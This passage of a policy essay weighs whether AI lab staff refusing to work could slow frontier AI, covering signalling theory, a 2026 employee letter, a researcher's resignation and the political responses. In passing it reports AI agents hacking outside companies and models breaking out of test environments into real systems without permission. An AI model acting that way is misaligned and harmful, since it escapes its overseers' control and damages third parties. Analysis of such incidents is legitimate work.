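But worried people often stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, yet he has kept his job. Marks said companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. If a lab's employees think the world is safer with their lab in the lead, many of them could be worried and very few willing to refuse. The argument that refusal backfires would then partly defeat itself, because Anthropic's staff would be less likely to refuse if they believed it, and Anthropic would lose less.

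Who refused would also depend on the issue. DeepMind had the lowest share of signatures of the three companies, but its British staff have gone furthest in organising. Nolan reported in May that they began seeking a union after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. A refusal over weapons might slow DeepMind most, while one over the pace of research might slow Anthropic most.

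Ordinary resignations have already made the distribution of worried staff across labs more uneven, as when OpenAI lost nearly half its long-term safety staff in 2024. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up". Some stayed in the industry, including Jan Leike, who went to Anthropic. Each such move leaves one lab with fewer worried staff and another with more, so a later refusal would affect the second lab even more.

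The people who fill these posts are not always less concerned. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left this summer, followed by its head of ethics. By 28 July the company had a new head of safety, Saachi Jain, who had signed the petition. One appointment is weak evidence of what would happen if a lab had to replace dozens of safety staff at once and many of the obvious candidates refused.

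### What a careful lab would do with its lead

A lost lead matters only if the careful lab would have used it differently from the lab that overtakes it. Anthropic has the better reputation for caution. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and ranked it first in five of six areas, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But a higher grade than its competitors' doesn't prove that Anthropic would stop when it should.

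Critics doubt that refusal would slow the most cautious labs first. Anthropic has removed from its charter a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes AI companies as going full speed ahead while all but begging for regulation or a global pause.

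Ellen goes further in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, arguing that a lab's safety staff make it more dangerous. Their presence makes the company look serious, which helps it recruit idealistic capability researchers, win over politicians and sell products. Their methods also make models easier to turn into products. Ellen would rather see less talented people with worse reputations take these jobs, and so welcomes the selection effect that others fear. This seems risky, because a lab could lose its good reputation and still keep its chips and customers.

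Some evidence supports the companies. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, although he expected pressure to race to make it cut corners eventually. Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for continuing because he thinks the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness and that racing "at all costs" seems absurd. Nine days before he published this, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

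Anthropic's position on pausing weakens the case for protecting its lead. The company argued in June that a lab pausing alone would achieve little, so it would presumably not use its lead to pause unless other labs stopped too. Mowshowitz also doubts that developers will often be willing to use up their entire lead for safety.

Anthropic would probably be somewhat more careful than its competitors with a very dangerous model, for example by testing it longer before release, so there is some value in having it ahead. But a three-week lead would leave little time for extra testing before a competitor caught up, so losing that lead to a refusal would matter less than critics of refusal suppose. A six-month lead would be much more valuable to protect.

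### Making a refusal less lopsided

The conditional pledge proposed in May takes effect only when N people at every listed lab have signed, which prevents a refusal at Anthropic alone. Some labs could still lose more people than others, because everyone who has signed then stops work. If N were 100, Anthropic might lose 500 people and SpaceXAI 100. Organisers could instead let the same share of staff stop at each lab, chosen by lot from those who signed. The lab with the smallest share of signers would then limit the refusal at every lab, and if nobody at SpaceXAI signed, there would be no refusal.

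Job moves make it harder to gather signatures at less cautious labs. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* asks people to revoke their pledge if they leave the lab where they made it. A worried researcher who signed at SpaceXAI and then moved to Anthropic would therefore lower the count at SpaceXAI, where signatures are scarcest.

Staff could also stay at the lab and refuse only capability tasks, while still doing safety work and arguing with their managers. This would preserve much of the lab's culture but not its lead, because the capability work would go undone, as in a walkout. Gao's pledge avoids that problem mainly because he addressed it to safety staff, who do little capability work. A pretraining team that made the same pledge would be withdrawing a substantial amount of labour.

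The commenters under Gao's post argued about one borderline task, training models from human ratings of their answers. Researchers presented this as a safety method, but it also helped turn language models into popular products. Gao said his pledge would have ruled out working directly on improving it. The commenter who opposed quitting replied that future alignment methods will also advance capabilities, so a researcher who avoids every contribution to capabilities will contribute nothing to alignment either. *What just happened?*, an essay critical of the alignment community, blames its members for letting the boundary between the two kinds of research erode, partly because they were too afraid to criticise powerful people in public. If that boundary has eroded, managers may relabel capability tasks as alignment work, and staff who refuse only capability tasks could end up doing them.

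Others would rather stay, do whatever work the lab gives them and try to influence its decisions. 80,000 Hours roughly agreed in its reply to Ellen, saying that a job at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers. Another reply pointed out that managers can easily dismiss a safety researcher who talks about extinction, since worrying is their job, but find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer. The engineer may also see projects that the company keeps from its safety team.

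Ellen answers that a company can order its staff to do research they never signed up for, and fire them if they refuse. Long hours among well-paid colleagues also wear down people's judgement. Staff have had some success over contracts and political donations, but the pace of research is harder to change because competitors largely set it. Anthropic's chief executive signed a petition for the means to slow AI, but his company has not slowed down. Worried employees below him are unlikely to slow it by persuasion when he has not. They would have more bargaining power if enough of them had agreed on the conditions under which they would stop work.

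## What refusal achieves as a public signal

A refusal could matter even if the labs lost no research time, because it would show outsiders how dangerous the people building AI think it is. Outsiders have few other ways to find out. Benton (2026) warns in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

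As a public signal, a refusal would delay frontier AI mainly by prompting governments to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refusal directly delays the frontier by two weeks and also adds five percentage points to the chance of a law that slows every lab by a year. The higher chance of a law adds about 18 days of expected delay, slightly more than the direct effect. So a small change in the political odds could matter as much as the lost research, if a refusal does change them.

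### Why the cost of a warning matters

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a costly act can convince people when saying something would not. In his example, employers can't tell which applicants will produce 1 and which will produce 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, because abler people find studying easier. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studied would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they get without studying, so they don't study. A more productive worker who studies is left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so they do. Employers can then tell the two groups apart, even if the workers learned nothing.

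A warning is more credible if it requires a sacrifice that sincere people are more willing to make than insincere people. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a researcher is frightened of AI. If 90% of frightened researchers and 60% of the others would sign a letter, a signature raises the outsider's estimate to 60%. If 5% of frightened researchers and 0.1% of the others would give up their careers by resigning, a resignation raises the estimate from 50% to 98%.

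What researchers give up by refusing is evidence only of their sincerity, though. In Spence's model, workers signal their own ability, which they already know, but AI researchers don't know whether AI will kill anyone. A hundred refusals are also weaker evidence of danger if the researchers got their fears from one another than if they reached them separately.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people can respond to a failing organisation by leaving (exit) or by staying and pressing for change (voice). A letter is voice, a quiet resignation is exit, and a public resignation is both. A strike is voice backed by a temporary exit. Hirschman thought managers listen more to people who could leave, but that an organisation can lose its best critics if leaving is too easy. Cautious labs face this second risk.

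The table ranks four acts from cheapest to most expensive for each person.

| Act | Cost to each person | What weakens it as a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signed letter | A few minutes, and some risk if managers disagree | The employer's approval |
| Conditional pledge | Little until enough others sign, then months of pay and perhaps the job | A trigger that nobody expects to be reached |
| Strike | Pay for as long as it lasts, and perhaps the job | A low turnout |
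| Resignation from the industry | All future pay from the labs, and any shares not yet earned | A job at a rival, or a fortune already made |

The order of the last two can reverse, since a striker who is fired may lose as much as someone who resigns. A strike also costs far more in total. If 300 training leads stopped work for six months, and each lost pay equal to Anthropic's average cost per employee over that period, they would give up about $195 million in total.

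### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. According to SiliconANGLE, its one request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A day later, the letter had 1,224 signatories by Mowshowitz's count.

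The signatories wanted the option of a pause but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The executives who signed included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines.

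Most signatories risked very little. Andrew Trask counted the signatures from the three largest sources and found that 82% came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both endorsed the letter. OpenAI staff who signed before their employer endorsed it may have risked more, but their chief scientist signed too. A signature from SpaceXAI, whose staff were conspicuously missing from the list, would have been stronger evidence of conviction.

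Signing still carried a risk for some people. In the copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24%) withheld their names. An anonymous signature is a weak signal on its own, because managers can't punish the signer. But so many people probably wouldn't have withheld their names if they had all thought signing was safe.

The executives' signatures are harder to interpret because they could have signed despite their commercial interests or because of them. A slowdown would seem to hurt a company that makes money from rapid progress, but a leading company could also gain from rules that hold back its competitors.

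Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this badly about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz thought the wording was deliberately vague, and that this was worth it because people with different views of the danger could all sign. He is probably right about the tactics, but the vagueness makes it harder to tell from a signature what the signer believes.

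I would put more weight on what the signatories learned about one another.

 

Before July, a worried engineer at OpenAI could not know how many people at Anthropic or Google felt the same way. Anyone organising a conditional pledge now has a better idea of whom to ask. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, became substantially more hopeful that the world would choose a safer path, largely because of the letter.

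### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon gave up more to make his warning. After three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, the 27-year-old pretraining researcher announced on 8 September 2026 that he was quitting Anthropic and leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people developing AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

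Coxon's criticism was narrower than many headlines suggested. He said the labs' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, but he did not call it fake. He told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep), according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Most researchers who had resigned over safety before him had presumably already earned theirs. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but a successful campaign to slow AI would probably make them worth less.

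Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million in its first 48 hours. Leike was much more senior than Coxon and had also given up a job, so neither seniority nor personal sacrifice can explain why Coxon's post had about 25 times as many views as his.

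Several colleagues backed Coxon in public, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". News reports such as International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) soon presented Benton as part of a wave of departures, along with Josh Engels of Google DeepMind, who was also moving into independent safety research. But Benton had left to join the evaluation group METR before Coxon resigned. He wrote on 11 September, about two weeks after leaving, and Coxon's post had only led him to explain his decision sooner.

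### What followed, and what caused it

The same care is needed with the political and company responses, because much was already under way.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 17 July | The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a plan for regulating AI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked outside companies |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish the Pacing the Frontier letter |
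| 4 September | State lawmakers ask the labs to agree on a way to pace development |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development, and three rivals agree |
| 30 September | The New York Times reports that Greg Brockman has dropped a political donation |

On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for the labs to pace their work. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had agreed by evening. Amodei proposed that labs admit independent evaluators and give them offices, access badges and company laptops. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he immediately committed Anthropic to this, and that Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. Musk's reply did not commit SpaceXAI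 to admitting evaluators.

Coxon can't have given the executives these ideas. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that their companies were already discussing a shared standards body, which Hassabis had proposed in July. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three published plans included independent testing. Before Coxon resigned, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws had also called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published.

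He probably did affect the timing. The four rivals had not backed a slower pace in the seven weeks between OpenAI's disclosure and his resignation, but they did so within four days of his resigning. Musk's agreement is the vaguest of the four and also the most surprising, since SpaceXAI had stayed out of the July letter, although Musk had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

OpenAI's change of position on state laws owes more to its own staff. In early September, the New York lawmaker Alex Bores was still citing its efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, according to Axios. By 2 October, the company had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. Employees told Curi that they had helped cause the change. People usually overrate their own influence, but a source close to the Trump administration,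 who had no reason to flatter them, complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. OpenAI attributed its positions to how quickly its technology was advancing.

The evidence is best for the donation by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a group that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI rules, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). He then told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal Slack messages and credited employees with the reversal. But this was pressure on a manager from people he needed, so it is weak evidence of whether warnings persuade the public.

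Members of Congress at first responded mostly with statements. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Berkowitz reported that some legislators begged House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and act. Senator Bernie Sanders had already been pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, so Coxon did not prompt that effort. By mid-September, OpenAI was backing another bill, the FRONTIER Act. Rubio-Licht took this support as a sign that the industry was looking for new ways to be held accountable.

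Security incidents are a strong rival explanation for all of this. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), the New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer called the warnings from people building AI serious, but he said the incidents made the need for mandatory rules clear.

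Public anger might also explain why Sharma's warning did so much worse than Coxon's, since opinion had turned against data centres only in February and March. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Congressional elections were also less than two months away.

Most likely, the incidents and the anger made some response probable, and the resignation helped determine when it came. Earlier resignations without those conditions achieved much less. Organisers of a refusal could not count on repeating Coxon's success without similar incidents and anger.

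### Whether warnings change opinion

*Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and the executives' statements. Attention and post views don't show that anyone changed their mind. The data-centre polls are about electricity and land as much as extinction. A survey that asked the same people about AI risk before and after 8 September would be much better evidence.

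Experiments suggest that warnings have some effect. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports experiments in which more than 10,000 people were shown news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophic risks, without making them less concerned about present harms. But the case for refusal as a signal depends on a warning being more persuasive when the expert has given something up, which the experiments did not test.

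The 2023 "pause letter" shows what a public signal can do when it requires little of the people sending it. That March, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and more than 50,000 people signed within two months. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a pause. One, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line", and another had not read the whole letter.

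Most respondents wanted attention from developers, regulators or the public. The psychiatry professor Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. No pause followed, but the letter did fairly well by the signatories' own standard because it set off an enormous public argument. The sample is small and those who replied may be unusual, but it was a mistake to treat every one of the 50,000 signatures as a vote for a pause.

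The 2026 letter is easier to interpret because its signatories worked at the companies concerned and made one modest request. But such a modest request is poor evidence that they would accept a real slowdown, let alone give up their pay to bring one about.

### Why a warning might fail

Some people hear warnings from AI companies as advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and the shares he lost support that claim. Executives' warnings are less convincing because they canוכ keep selling AI while making them. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies. He was in effect asking them to back their warnings with a sacrifice.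 Altman's announcement that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do, comes closer to that than his posts did, although a company can have other reasons to delay a listing.

Repetition might also wear the public out, though it had not by September. In 2025, more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety. Coxon's post came after that and other warnings, yet it reached by far the largest audience. Fortune's reporter greeted the post with "Another day, another doomsday AI post" and thought such posts left people anxious and unsure what to do. The public could tire of the warnings later, particularly if the decade ends without anything terrible happening.

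Lichtenberg raises a subtler problem, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then they repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right. Public opinion formed this way may also fade quickly.

The most awkward objection for people who warn about AI is that they stay in their jobs. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found Hubinger's reply more shocking than Coxon's resignation. Hubinger shared Coxon's fear but kept his job at a company building AI.

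How much this should count against him depends on how many frightened researchers one expects to resign. In the earlier example, only 5% would, so learning that someone has stayed lowers an outsider's estimate of the chance that they are frightened from 50% to 49%. If the outsider expected 80% to resign, the estimate would fall to 17%. Benton's account supports expecting few resignations. Many safety researchers want to do right, Benton writes, but feel that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place. Most of the public has never heard that argument and may well expect most frightened researchers to resign.

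Hirschman observed that American officials who doubted the Vietnam War seldom resigned in protest, and that their colleagues could safely ignore them because their objections were predictable. A joint refusal would be harder to dismiss than letters, because the researchers would have stopped doing the work they called dangerous.

A public refusal could also backfire. If organisers called a strike and only 50 people joined, after more than 1,200 had signed a letter, legislators would conclude that the other signatories were not very worried. Some would have stayed at work because of a visa or a mortgage, but outsiders could not tell. A conditional pledge reduces this risk because nobody stops work until enough people have signed, though a public tally stuck at 12 would also be embarrassing.

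A large strike could send the public a credible signal even if it failed. If a thousand researchers walked out and the labs fired them all, research might hardly slow. But the public would have seen a thousand people give up some of the best-paid jobs in the world, which is much harder to dismiss as marketing than a letter their chief executives had signed.
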